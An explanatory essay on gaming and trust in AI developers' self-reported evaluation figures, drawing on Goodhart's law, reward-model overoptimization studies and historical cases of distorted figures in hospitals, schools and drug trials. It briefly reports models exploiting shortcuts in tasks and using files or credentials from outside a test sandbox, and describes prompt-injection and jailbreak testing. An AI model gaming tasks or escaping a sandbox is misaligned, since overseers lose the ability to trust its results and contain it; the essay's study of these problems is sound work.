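# Gaming and trust in AI developers' own evaluation data

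## Who produces evaluation figures for AI systems, and what depends on them

An AI evaluation is one or more tests of what an AI system can do or how it behaves. In the simplest kind, the tester asks the system questions and grades the answers. In more complex kinds, the system works through a long task with a browser or a command line, and the tester also examines the steps it took. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare models.

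Most of what the public knows about the abilities and risks of AI systems comes from developers, the organisations that build the models and control whether and how to release them. When developers release a model, they usually publish a system card, a document that reports their evaluations of it. Details of how they got the results can be scant, according to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026). A result that a developer reports about its own model is a first-party result. Reporting first-party results is not wrong in itself, but each one depends on a series of decisions by the developer, which has a stake in the result.

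### Five steps behind one figure

The decisions fall into five steps: choosing the test; choosing the model version, prompt, tools and computing budget; running the test; scoring it; and deciding what to publish. An example of an evaluation figure is the score of 99.79% that OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) gives its new model for resisting indirect prompt injection, up from 96.23%. An indirect prompt injection is an instruction that an attacker hides in material the model will read, such as a web page, hoping the model will follow it.

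OpenAI ran the prompt-injection test with GPT-Red, its own automated attacker. It retired two older prompt-injection tests because recent models scored too close to the top for the tests to distinguish between them. Retiring them was reasonable, but it ended the series of scores that outsiders could have used to compare Astra with older models. OpenAI also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so the training and the test had a common source. For its fixed set of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to drop its refusals), OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker program that it had kept out of training. It doesn't describe a similar split where it reports the prompt-injection score.

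The set-up can matter more than the test. A model runs inside a harness, the software that supplies tools, memory and retries. Evaluators call getting a model to show its full ability, through prompts, tools, retries or further training, elicitation. In the text beside the 99.79%, OpenAI doesn't state which tools Astra had or how many attempts the attacker got. Astra's result depended heavily on the set-up in a different test, ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve* explains that Astra scored 99.9% with a harness that let it keep its own reasoning from one move to the next. ARC Prize, the foundation behind the benchmark, has a standard harness that removes this reasoning after every move, and the same model scored 62.7% with it.

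The number of tokens (word fragments) a model is allowed to read and write has a similar effect. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) cites a hacking exercise in which the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, raised a model's limit from 10 million to 100 million tokens. Performance improved by up to 59% and was still rising at the highest limit.

A developer can also rely on an older model's evaluations when it releases an update. In February 2026 Google released an updated "Deep Think" mode of Gemini 3 that scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a reasoning benchmark on which Gemini 3 Pro had reached 31.1%. The Midas Project, an advocacy group that tracks companies' safety policies, asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations. Gallagher reports in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* that a Google spokesperson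 replied that the mode ran on the older model and that the existing evaluations applied. Google later added that it had done further safety evaluations.

Running a test requires judgment. Models can give different answers to the same question, so someone must decide how many runs to make and what to do with the ones that crash or end in a refusal. Outsiders who repeat a developer's test often find subtle problems, such as implementation errors or a surprising sensitivity to small changes in the prompt, according to *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from Frontier Model Forum, the industry body of the large developers. OpenAI itself found that it had misconfigured its evaluation on HealthBench, a medical benchmark, and revised the model's scores nineteen days after publishing the Astra card.

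OpenAI scored Astra by averaging its success over all the attacked queries. A reader who sees the resulting "99.79%" probably does not have a persistent attacker in mind. For one of its jailbreak tests, OpenAI used a stricter rule, under which the model passes at a budget of *n* attempts only if it withstands all *n*. The two rules can give very different results. If a model withstands each attempt with probability *p*, and the attempts are independent, it withstands all of them with probability *pⁿ*. With *p* = 0.9979, that gives about 81% for a hundred attempts and 12% for a thousand. With the earlier 96.23%, it gives about 2% for a hundred. These numbers are only an illustration, because real attempts are not independent (a failed attack will often fail again, and a good attacker learns), and OpenAI reports no comparable figures.

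Scoring a test also involves deciding what counts as a success. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, first estimated that GPT-5.4 could handle tasks that take a person about 13 hours. OpenAI reports that the estimate fell to about 6 hours after METR's reviewers removed the successes the model had achieved by exploiting shortcuts.

Developers also decide which results to publish and in what form. OpenAI led with the success rate, but it could have reported just as accurately that failures fell from 3.77% to 0.21%, an eighteenfold drop. Results from Anthropic's test of how many known software vulnerabilities a model can rediscover can also be presented in several ways. Claude Mythos 5.2 found 89.6% of 1,829, and the earlier Opus 5.5 found 81.3%. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports this as a 10.2% relative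 increase. It is also a gain of 8.3 percentage points, or a 44% cut in the share of vulnerabilities missed. Readers can convert between these figures, but outsiders cannot correct for a test that the developer ran and left out.

### Two directions of incentive

Developers want high scores on benchmarks of ability because high scores help sell their models. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* reports that Astra scored 5.5 points higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 on a benchmark of professional work, "at just 5% of the cost". Even small margins get attention. Google's Gemini 4 Carbon led Claude Opus 5.5 by a single point when it took first place on the Intelligence Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, and Tom's Hardware's *Google reveals new Gemini 4 Carbon AI model* (2026) put the narrow win in its headline. Claude Fable 5.2 then overtook it, and PYMNTS's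 *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* notes that both companies cite the index. Very large sums are at stake. When GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November 2026, OpenAI was raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion and Anthropic was days from its stock-market debut, according to Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026).

Dangerous-capability tests, by contrast, give developers a reason to want low scores. They check whether a model could, for instance, help someone make a biological weapon or break into well-defended computers. Large developers have each written a safety framework, a policy that ties safeguards or release decisions to evaluation results. The framework sets capability thresholds, levels of dangerous ability at which the developer must add stronger safeguards. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) groups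 many of its tests by the threshold they inform, with one set for "High" biological capability and another for "Critical". In its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, Anthropic places the model above its threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons and below the one for novel weapons, and applies the same expanded biological safeguards as for two earlier models.

A finding that a model is above a capability threshold can create substantial work and restrictions for its developer. After OpenAI decided that Astra might reach the Critical level in cybersecurity, it encrypted the stored copies of the model, monitored all of its tool use and paused internal work that did not comply. It also planned to limit access to Astra's most advanced cyber abilities to a group of testers at first. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has described "an enormous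 amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", as quoted by Gallagher. He added that he does not believe Anthropic made unreasonable calls under that pressure, but because he is a company insider, this reassurance is weaker evidence than his admission of the pressure.

A small difference in these figures can decide whether a threshold counts as crossed. One of Anthropic's tests for Opus 5.5 is whether AI has produced a sustained doubling in the pace of the company's research and development, and Anthropic found that it had not. METR later estimated the speed-up inside Anthropic at about 1.9 times and possibly as much as 3, according to *Fable and Mythos 5.2* by the commentator thezvi. METR's estimate concerns a more advanced internal model, but thezvi uses it to dispute Anthropic's judgement that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed the related threshold.

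Despite the pressure on them, developers do report findings that count against them. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical ability in a model it had yet to release, a conclusion based partly on its own tests. In November it classed GPT-6.2 Astra as High for AI self-improvement, the first model it had released externally at that level. thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* credited the company with "admitting this rather than dodging".

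A high score on some tests is both a selling point and a safety concern. A model that finds software vulnerabilities can help both defenders and attackers, so Anthropic can advertise the 89.6% score and also restrict access to the model that achieved it. Tests of resistance to prompt injection don't create this conflict, because customers and the staff who decide on release both want a high score.

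### Reporting duties in law

Until recently, a developer that ignored its own safety framework risked only embarrassment. California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and follow it. Each violation carries a penalty of up to $1 million. New York's RAISE Act imposes a similar duty from January 2027. In the European Union, the AI Act requires providers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them, and developers that sign the accompanying code of practice accept framework duties much like those in the American laws.

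These laws leave most of the substance to developers, who choose the tests and set the thresholds. Gallagher finds no mechanism in the laws for independently checking that a developer followed its framework. A company's own test result can therefore decide whether it has a legal duty to act, which gives developers a legal reason to prefer low danger scores and to keep their promises vague. Shortly before SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy it. Gallagher, who campaigns for stricter rules, calls this document significantly thinner than the company's voluntary policy and says it attaches no binding safeguards to its risk tiers. The policy analyst Dean Ball has defended the open-ended design of SB 53, arguing that the technology changes too fast for legislators to define the best standards. Both can be right, since a court would struggle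 to enforce a standard that legislators cannot yet write.

The state laws may not last in their present form. In March 2026 the White House recommended that federal law override state AI laws, but it did not propose any federal requirement for safety frameworks. The document that six technology companies signed at the White House in September is voluntary.

### Three questions about a figure

Readers who distrust a figure may doubt that the test as described produced it, that it is representative of all the results the developer obtained, or that it measures what they take it to measure.

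An accurate figure can still be unrepresentative or misinterpreted. Astra's 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 appears to be accurate, since ARC Prize tested the model itself, but it does not represent the results if quoted without the 62.7%. It is also not proof of human-like general intelligence. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* reports ARC Prize's point that the benchmark's closed, rule-bound puzzles leave out the open-ended complexity of the real world.

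A figure can mislead because of honest error, gaming or fraud. An honest error is a mistake that the person who made it would correct on finding it. Gaming means making permitted choices in the five steps so that the figure improves more than what it is meant to measure, though every published sentence may still be true. Fraud means knowingly reporting something false, such as a score from a test that nobody ran.

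Change logs are a good place to find honest errors. Anthropic lowered one score from 70.7% to 70.6% in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6. It made a more serious correction in its *System Card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4.5, where it had written that it trained the model only on the public training items of ARC-AGI-1, an earlier benchmark in the ARC series. It had actually trained on a mix that included the public test items. Anthropic replaced a chart of public-test scores with results from a semi-private set it had not trained on.

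An outsider can seldom tell error from gaming by looking at a single figure. A series of figures is more informative, because honest mistakes should fall in both directions, while gaming favours the developer. Even a clear bias in the developer's favour does not prove intent, because staff who recheck only the disappointing scores will push the results upwards unintentionally.

### The case for developer collection

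One reason to let developers do the measuring, despite these problems, is that they have models and data that outsiders can't use without their help. To test how well Claude Opus 5.5 could run a covert influence campaign, Anthropic used a variant of the model with reduced safety training, so that refusals would not hide the ability. To look for misbehaviour in ordinary work, OpenAI ran a simulation on more than 54,000 coding tasks from inside the company.

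Developers also know how to get the most out of their own models. GPT-5.5 did better in OpenAI's simulated hacking exercises when the harness condensed the earlier part of a long session and kept what mattered for the task. An evaluator who left that feature out would have understated the danger. Repeating a large set of tests takes a lot of time and computing power, and some of the methods reveal trade secrets or dangerous information. Although the Frontier Model Forum speaks for the developers, it describes a real shortage of outside organisations that can do such work rigorously and securely.

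Developers also depend on their own evaluation figures. Their staff work with a new model before anyone else does, and if it breaks rules, it does so first on the company's own machines, so a developer that misled itself about the figures would be the first to suffer. OpenAI reached its August conclusion about Astra from evaluations of the previous few days, sooner than most outside reviews could have started. It later held back GPT-6.1 Astra because the model fell short at staying within its authorisation. Anthropic ran more than 1,800 scenarios in a deliberately weakened sandbox (a sealed-off test environment), most of which a model could solve only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, and Mythos 5.2 did so in 3.1%.

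This is a strong reason to expect developers to measure carefully, but a much weaker reason to expect them to publish carefully, because the company knows what it needs to know once its own staff have seen the result.

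## Goodhart's law: why a measure changes when it becomes a target

A developer that gains from a high or low score will try to produce one, and those efforts can change what the score means. Social scientists described this effect in the 1970s. It is now usually called Goodhart's law, the tendency of a measure to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. Several mechanisms can cause this. Some only exaggerate a real difference between two models, while others can leave a high score unrelated to ability.

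### Three statements of the law

Goodhart's law started as a remark about monetary policy. In 1971 the British monetary authorities adopted a new approach to managing money and credit. The economist Charles Goodhart reviewed their experience in *Problems of Monetary Management* (1975, reprinted in 1984) and found it "troublesome and at times unhappy". Statistical relationships that policymakers relied on had broken down. In a passage reposted on a blog as *goodharts law* (2018), Goodhart recalled that the breakdown seemed worst for the quantities that central banks had picked as targets. At a conference in Sydney in 1975, he said that "any observed statistical regularity will tend to collapse" once someone puts pressure on it "for control purposes", which he meant as a "humorous, throwaway line".

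Donald Campbell, an American psychologist who studied how to evaluate social programmes, reached a similar conclusion at about the same time. In *Assessing the Impact of Planned Social Change* (1976), he argued that the more people use a quantitative social indicator to make decisions, the stronger the pressure to corrupt it, and the more it will "distort and corrupt the social processes" it is meant to monitor. He had presented a version in May 1974, so his statement may well be the older one. One of his examples was Chicago, where people trusted census figures more than vote counts, even though officials took elaborate precautions to keep voting honest and few to protect the census. Campbell thought this trust was justified because votes decided jobs, money and power, while politicians had until recently made little use of the census.

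The familiar wording came two decades later. Hoskin (1996), in *The 'awful idea of accountability'*, wrote that "every measure which becomes a target becomes a bad measure". The anthropologist Marilyn Strathern cited him in *'Improving ratings'* (1997), a paper on the auditing of British universities, and reworded the claim as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Her example was the upper second-class degree, which distinguishes less between students the more people expect them to get one.

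Goodhart's statement is about a relationship between two quantities that breaks down when the central bank uses it to steer, even if both figures are accurate and nobody cheats. Campbell's is about people who have something to gain, and it adds that the activity being measured is harmed too. Strathern's covers any measure and any target, but it leaves out the mechanism and Campbell's point that the pressure to corrupt a measure grows as the measure is used more for decisions. A reader who knows only her wording might conclude that a benchmark is sound until it becomes a target and worthless afterwards. Campbell's version is more useful for judging AI evaluations because the pressure on a benchmark can range from slight to enormous.

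### Four mechanisms

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways the link between a goal and its measure can fail, and notes that they often occur together.

A *regressional* failure happens because every imperfect measure contains some error, and anyone who selects the highest score also selects for errors in its favour. The model at the top of a leaderboard is probably good and probably also a bit lucky. When Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on the Artificial Analysis index by a single point, the best guess at its real lead was therefore less than a point. (A developer that reports the best of many runs inflates its score for the same reason.)

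An *extremal* failure happens when selection pushes the measure into a range where its relationship with the goal no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a wind gauge that reads too low in winds stronger than it was designed for. Benchmarks, including the prompt-injection tests that OpenAI retired, have a similar upper limit. When models have nearly mastered a test, the remaining differences in their scores may come from a few faulty items rather than from ability.

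A *causal* failure happens when someone acts on the measure, or on something connected to it, without advancing the goal. Suppose that models which do well on a multiple-choice science test also tend to be useful to working chemists, because better training improves both. A developer then trains its model in multiple-choice technique, such as eliminating unlikely options. The score rises but the model's usefulness to chemists doesn't, even though the two really were correlated before the developer intervened.

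An *adversarial* failure requires a second party that has a different aim and knows which measure the first party will use. For example, a regulator might require expensive safeguards for any model that scores above a certain level on a hacking test. A developer could then avoid the expense by testing its model with a small computing budget and reporting the low score. Manheim and Garrabrant call it a "cobra effect" when the regulator's own incentive prompts the behaviour. The name comes from a possibly invented story in which the authorities in colonial India paid a bounty for dead cobras and people bred cobras to collect it. The second party can also be the model being tested, as when GPT-5.4 exploited shortcuts in METR's tasks.

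A remedy for one mechanism can be useless against another. Adding questions to a test reduces random error, and so reduces the regressional effect. It would not solve the problem of the developer with the small computing budget, whose score would be more precise but still low.

### How much of a lead is real

The regressional case is simple enough to calculate. Suppose a model's score is *S = A + E*, where *A* is its ability and *E* is the error. Suppose too that, across the models under comparison, *A* and *E* are independent and normally distributed (each follows a bell curve). A reader sees *S* and wants the best estimate of *A*.

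For normal variables, the best estimate is a straight line in *S* with slope Cov(*A*, *S*) / Var(*S*). The variance, Var, is the square of the standard deviation and measures how widely values spread. The covariance, Cov, measures how far two quantities move together. Because *A* and *E* are independent, Cov(*A*, *A + E*) is just Var(*A*), and Var(*S*) is Var(*A*) + Var(*E*). For two models, this gives:

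expected ability gap = score gap × Var(*A*) / (Var(*A*) + Var(*E*))

If the standard deviations of ability and error are both 10 points, the fraction is 100 / (100 + 100), or one half, and a model that leads by 20 points has an expected lead in ability of 10. Suppose developers then tune their models to the test, some much more than others, and the standard deviation of the error rises to 20. The fraction falls to 100 / (100 + 400), or one fifth, and the same 20-point lead implies an expected lead in ability of only 4 points. The chance that the leader is the better model falls from about 84% to about 62%.

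The model with the higher score is still more likely to be the better one, even after the tuning. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a paper on theoretical problems in the design of intelligent agents, treats regressional error as the easiest form of Goodhart's law to correct, because a statistician can shrink the score by the right fraction ("just use Bayes"). That works if the statistician knows the two variances, but for a commercial benchmark, the variance of the error depends on how hard each developer tuned its model, which outsiders usually don't know.

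Who does the tuning also matters. If every developer's tuning added the same 15 points, the gaps between models would not change, and only people who took the scores at face value would be misled. But developers with weaker models may have more reason to tune. Error and ability would then be negatively correlated, and the fraction would become (Var(*A*) + Cov(*A*, *E*)) / (Var(*A*) + Var(*E*) + 2Cov(*A*, *E*)). With standard deviations of 10 and 20 and a correlation of −0.5, the covariance is −100 and the top of the fraction is zero, so a 20-point lead would be no evidence about which model is better.

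### Rewarding one task when there are two

Setting a target can do damage even if the score stays accurate. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), the economists Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom modelled a worker who has several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure well. The worker earns a fixed wage plus a bonus that rises with the measured results, and chooses how much effort to give each task. One of their examples was a proposal to tie teachers' pay to test scores, which might lead teachers to neglect pupils' curiosity and creative thinking.

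The effect of a larger bonus for the measured task depends on whether the two tasks compete. They compete when more work on one makes further work on the other harder, as when both use the same hours. In that case, a larger bonus draws effort away from the unmeasured task.

An example with invented numbers shows how strong this effect can be. Let *m* be the effort on the measured task and *u* the effort on the unmeasured one. The worker gets a bonus *b* for each unit of *m* and satisfaction worth 10 from each unit of *u*. The total burden of the effort is (*m*² + *u*² + *mu*)/2. The worker adds effort to each task until the extra burden equals the extra benefit, which gives *b = m + u/2* and *10 = u + m/2*. With a bonus of 10, each task gets about 6.7 units. If the employer raises the bonus to 15, *m* doubles to 13.3 and *u* halves to 3.3. Without the *mu* term, which makes the tasks compete,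 *u* would stay at 10 whatever the bonus.

Holmström and Milgrom concluded that employers should often reduce the bonus on a measured task when an unmeasured task also matters. A fixed wage can be the best contract even if the employer has a good, objective measure of part of the work.

An AI developer faces a similar choice about its engineers' time. The engineers can work on raising a coding benchmark score or on something no benchmark covers, such as getting the model to admit when it hasn't finished a job. If rankings reward the first heavily enough, the model may get worse overall even though its coding score is still a good measure of coding. An outsider who reran the test would not find this problem. The argument is weaker where the tasks help each other. Better general training often improves both measured and unmeasured abilities, in which case rewarding one improves the other too.

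### An experiment with a known right answer

People who suspect that a score no longer tracks the goal it was meant to measure can usually observe only the score. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) built a setting in which they could observe both.

Developers often train language models with a reward model, a second model that predicts which of two answers a person would prefer. The reward model measures human preference, and training turns that measure into a target. Collecting enough human judgements to see where the reward model fails would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of people. They used this "gold" model to label 100,000 pairs of answers, then trained smaller proxy reward models of 3 million to 3 billion parameters on those labels. Finally, they optimised answers against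 a proxy and tracked both the proxy's score and the gold model's score.

They optimised in two ways. In best-of-*n* sampling, the model writes *n* answers and the researchers keep the one with the highest proxy score. In reinforcement learning, training changes the model itself so that its answers earn higher scores. To express how far the optimisation had gone, the researchers used *d*, the square root of the KL divergence, a standard measure of how far the distribution of answers has moved from its starting point. The gold score *R* followed two curves, with constants α and β that the researchers fitted separately for each method:

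- Best-of-*n*: *R = d*(α − β*d*)
- Reinforcement learning: *R = d*(α − β log *d*)

On both curves, the gold score rises and then falls while the proxy score keeps climbing. The best-of-*n* curve peaks at *d* = α/(2β). At twice that distance, the chosen answers are no better than unselected ones. Gao and colleagues settled on this curve after seeing runs with *n* up to 1,000 and then checked it with *n* up to 60,000, so the fit is a prediction rather than an after-the-fact description.

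Regressional error can't explain the fall, because under the formula above, which Gao and colleagues also used, the expected gold score always rises with the proxy score. They attributed the decline mainly to extremal failure, which occurs as the answers drift away from the kind the proxy learned from. For instance, if longer answers were always better in its training data, a proxy will keep scoring longer answers higher after extra length has stopped helping. They did not expect adversarial effects, because they judged their models too weak to manipulate a reward model deliberately, but they warned that the curves might not hold for stronger models.

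Larger proxies and more preference data both improved gold scores. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies were hardly better than chance. The size of the model that wrote the answers made little difference to the gap between proxy and gold scores, though the researchers tried only two sizes. They also calculated that, under some simplifying assumptions, retraining the reward model on fresh data *k* times along the way raises the final gold score by β*d* log *k*, but the regressional part of the loss remains. If benchmarks behave similarly, regularly replacing the questions would reduce some kinds of distortion but not ordinary measurement error.

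The experiment is four years old, its models belonged to the GPT-3 series, and its gold standard was another model's scores rather than what people want. Later work has supported the general shape of the curve. Rafailov and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, used GPT-4's judgements as the gold standard and found that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train on preferences directly, without a separate reward model. A quadratic curve in *d* fitted about as well, so the rise and fall is better established than the exact formula.

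Gao and colleagues had not found a clean rule for the effect of the amount of preference data. In *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026) propose that the gain over the starting model grows roughly as √min(log *M*, *K*), where *M* is the number of comparisons and *K* is the KL divergence that the developer allows. They tested the rule with a 70-billion-parameter gold model and up to 300,000 comparisons, and it accounted for 97% to 99% of the variation. Because the rule uses the logarithm of *M*, going from 3,000 comparisons to 300,000 would raise the ceiling on the gain by only about a quarter. A developer that lets *K* grow well beyond log *M* gains nothing from the extra optimisation and risks making the model worse.

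### When a target stays informative

These results count against the most literal reading of Strathern's sentence. In Gao and colleagues' runs, optimising an imperfect measure improved the real goal for some time before it did harm. A score can still be a good guide under moderate pressure, and also under heavy pressure if the models differ much more in ability than in tuning.

A measure also stays reliable as a target when the easiest way to raise the score is to improve the ability it measures. A developer can't easily tune a model to problems that are written after training ends and drawn from the work that users need. It also helps if the people who gain from a figure don't produce it. Campbell pointed out that the American cost-of-living index seemed relatively immune to distortion, although it was already a recognised tool for social decisions, and he wanted researchers to find out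 why. He also expected that using several imperfect indicators together would reduce the problem, but acknowledged that another scholar doubted it.

Goodhart's law alone does not give the size of a distortion. In the calculations above, the same 20-point lead corresponded to 10 points of ability, 4 points or none, depending on how the errors arose. The shape of the errors matters as well as their spread. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, also treat a measure as the goal plus an error, and they find only a weak effect when the errors are normally distributed. But if the errors follow a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's, so that huge errors are rare but not negligible, then among the highest scores, a higher score goes with a worse result on the goal, because the largest errors produce the top scores. A scoring bug that lets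 a model pass every task without solving any would be an error of this kind.

Measuring the size of the distortion requires a second measurement that nobody has had a reason to influence. Gao and colleagues used their gold model, and researchers in medicine, schools and industry have sometimes been able to compare official figures with independent records. For a commercial AI model, the nearest equivalent is usually a held-out set, made up of test items that the developer has never seen and so cannot have trained on. A held-out set can reveal tuning to particular questions, but if its items are of the same type as the public ones, it won't show whether the developer has neglected work that neither set covers.

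## How far reported figures were distorted in medicine, schools, industry and public services

Researchers have found second sets of records for hospitals, schools, drug companies and factories that the people who gained from the official figures did not control. In India, researchers also changed the conditions under which auditors reported and observed the effect on the figures.

### Waiting times in English hospitals

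From 2001 the British government gave every organisation in England's National Health Service (NHS) an annual star rating, which combined about 50 kinds of target into one published score. Managers with bad scores risked public embarrassment and dismissal. In *What's Measured Is What Matters*, Bevan and Hood (2006) call this regime "targets and terror" and compare its reported successes with the scattered evidence from inspectors, auditors and patients.

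Reported performance improved quickly. In 2002, 23% of patients spent more than four hours in an emergency department. By the spring of 2004, 5.3% did, even though more people were using the departments. Since 1996, ambulance services had been expected to reach 75% of life-threatening calls within eight minutes, but in 1999–2000 some managed only 40%. After the target began to count towards the star ratings, even the worst service reported nearly 70%. Scotland, Wales and Northern Ireland had no star ratings, so they serve as a rough control group. In March 2003, almost nobody in England was officially waiting more than 12 months for a planned hospital admission, compared with 10% of waiting patients in Scotland, 16% in Wales and 22% in Northern Ireland.

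In 2004–05, official figures showed that 96% of emergency patients spent less than four hours in the department, but only 77% of patients in an independent survey reported this. Patients can misremember how long they waited, but poor memory is unlikely to explain a gap of 19 points.

Ambulance response figures had two problems that the headline percentage would not have revealed. First, inspectors concluded that a third of ambulance services had "corrected" late responses to bring them under the eight-minute limit. When staff record response times honestly, the number of calls falls unevenly from one minute to the next, but the inspectors found charts with a spike at eight minutes and very few calls just after it. Second, the services disagreed about which calls were life-threatening. Some put fewer than 10% of emergency calls in that category and others more than 50%.

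Other hospitals met their targets without entering false numbers. Some brought in extra staff and cancelled operations during the weeks when the government measured performance. Some kept patients waiting in ambulances outside until staff were confident of seeing them within four hours. One hospital met its target for new eye appointments by cancelling and delaying follow-up appointments, which had no target. As a result, 25 patients lost their vision over two years. Holmström and Milgrom's model predicts this kind of harm to unmeasured work.

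Nobody knows how common this was, because nobody audited the data systematically. In spot checks at 41 hospital organisations, auditors found reporting errors at 19 and deliberate misreporting at three. Bevan and Hood, who count false reporting as gaming, put the share of organisations that gamed their figures at 7% to 33%, depending on the study.

They also could not say how much of the improvement was genuine, though some of it surely was. The share of surveyed patients who reported spending less than four hours rose from 69% in 2002–03 to 77% two years later, so patients did notice a change, though a smaller one than the official figures showed. Bevan (2009) argued in *Have targets done more harm than good in the English NHS?* that the targets had brought real improvements in care. A summary of his work by his university, LSE, quotes the writer Nicholas Timmins as having "no doubt" that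 the regime worked and that waiting times fell "sharply and steadily". But the targets covered only part of what hospitals do, and Bevan and Hood cite a study that found no relationship between a hospital's star rating and the clinical quality of its adult intensive care.

### Altered answer sheets in Chicago

Each May, pupils in Chicago's public schools took a multiple-choice test called the Iowa Test of Basic Skills. Before sending in the answer sheets, school staff erased stray pencil marks and darkened faint answers, which gave them a chance to change answers too. In *Rotten Apples*, Jacob and Levitt (2003) searched for cheating by teachers and administrators in the test records of pupils in grades three to seven from 1993 to 2000.

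They looked for two signs. One was a large gain in a class's scores that disappeared the next year, when most of the pupils had moved to other teachers. Jacob and Levitt ranked each class's average gain against those of all other classes, on a scale from 0 to 1. With *g* as the rank of this year's gain and *h* as the rank of the same pupils' gain the following year, they calculated:

score fluctuation = *g*² + (1 − *h*)²

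A class that ranks at 0.95 this year and 0.05 the next gets about 1.8. A class with an excellent teacher might rank at 0.95 and then fall to an ordinary 0.5, which gives about 1.15.

The other sign was a strange pattern of answers, such as a block of identical answers from many pupils, or pupils who missed easy questions but got hard ones right. Either sign can occur by chance, and in most classes the two were only weakly related. But among the classes with the strangest answers, the share with large score fluctuations was much higher. Jacob and Levitt used the excess over what the weak relationship predicted as their estimate of cheating, which was between 3.4% and 5.6% of classes a year, depending on the cut-offs they chose.

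Jacob and Levitt's estimate is probably too low. They tested their method by altering answers themselves, and when they changed six answers for half the pupils in a class, it detected the cheating less than 60% of the time. It wrongly flagged only 2% of simulated classes in which a good teacher had produced a similar gain.

Cheating also increased when low scores carried penalties. In 1996 the district began to put schools on probation if fewer than 15% of their pupils reached national norms in reading, and it soon stopped promoting pupils who scored below set minimums. In a class one standard deviation below average, the probation policy raised the chance of cheating on a given test by 0.43 percentage points and the promotion policy raised it by about 0.65, from a base of 1.1%. Classes well above average showed no significant change. The district threatened to close elementary schools and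 remove their staff, but it did not do so in those years.

The best evidence comes from a retest in 2002, which the researchers describe in Jacob and Levitt (2002), *Catching Cheating Teachers*. The district invited them to choose classes, and a few weeks after the ordinary test its own trained staff gave 117 of them a different version and guarded the answer sheets. The reading results, in points on a scale where a typical pupil gains about 15 a year, were as follows:

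| Classes | Gain on the ordinary test | Change on the retest |
|---|---|---|
| Strange answers, large gains | 28.8 | −16.2 |
| Strange answers, no unusual gains | 16.6 | −8.8 |
| Large gains, normal answers | 20.6 | +0.5 |
| Chosen at random (reading and maths combined) | 14.5 | −2.3 |

The classes with large gains and normal answers kept their gains in reading on the retest and lost only 3.3 points in maths. Their improvement was real, or at least lasted from one test to the next. This result doesn't fit two other explanations for falling scores, that pupils may try less hard on a retest that doesn't count and that unusually high scores tend to fall anyway. The method missed some cases. Four classes it had not flagged were retested because of anonymous tips, and they lost an average of 6.8 points in reading.

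If cheating inflates scores by 16 points in 5% of classes, the district's average rises by less than one point. The cheating matters far more to anyone looking for the most improved classes, because the classes with inflated scores are concentrated among them.

### Two accounts of the same drug trials

To sell a new drug in the United States, a company must register with the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) every trial it intends to rely on, stating in advance which outcome it will measure and how it will analyse the data. After each trial, it submits the results and raw data, and FDA statisticians check the analysis. Journals had no comparable power over companies, which could choose the trials and results they submitted.

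*Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (Turner, Matthews and colleagues, 2008) compared the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, involving 12,564 patients, with the matching journal articles. The FDA had judged 38 of the trials positive, and 37 of these were published. Of the 36 it had judged negative or questionable, 22 were not published, 11 were published as if they were positive, and three were published as negative or questionable. As a result, 94% of the published trials (48 of 51) appeared positive, while the FDA had judged only 51% of all the trials positive.

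In nine of the 11 trials that appeared as positive, the article left out the result for the outcome the company had chosen in advance, and in the other two it gave more prominence to a better result. An article could do either without reporting an incorrect number.

The drugs still worked better than a placebo, but by a smaller margin than reported in the journals. Turner and colleagues measured the margin as an effect size, which is the difference between the average results on the drug and on the placebo, divided by the standard deviation. It was 0.41 in the journals and 0.31 in the full FDA record, so the journal figure was about a third too high. For individual drugs the inflation ranged from 11% to 69%, so readers could not have corrected for it by reducing every published figure by the same percentage.

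The published articles showed little sign that trials were missing. One common check is a funnel plot, which shows whether small trials report larger benefits than big ones, as they tend to when disappointing small trials go unpublished. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* reports that plots of the published results did not suggest this pattern, even though the share of trials with unpublished results reached 67% for one drug.

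Both accounts of the trials came from the companies. The FDA's version was more reliable because the companies had to name the trials and outcomes in advance and hand over all the data. Turner and colleagues could not tell whether the companies had held back the unpublished trials or journal editors had rejected them.

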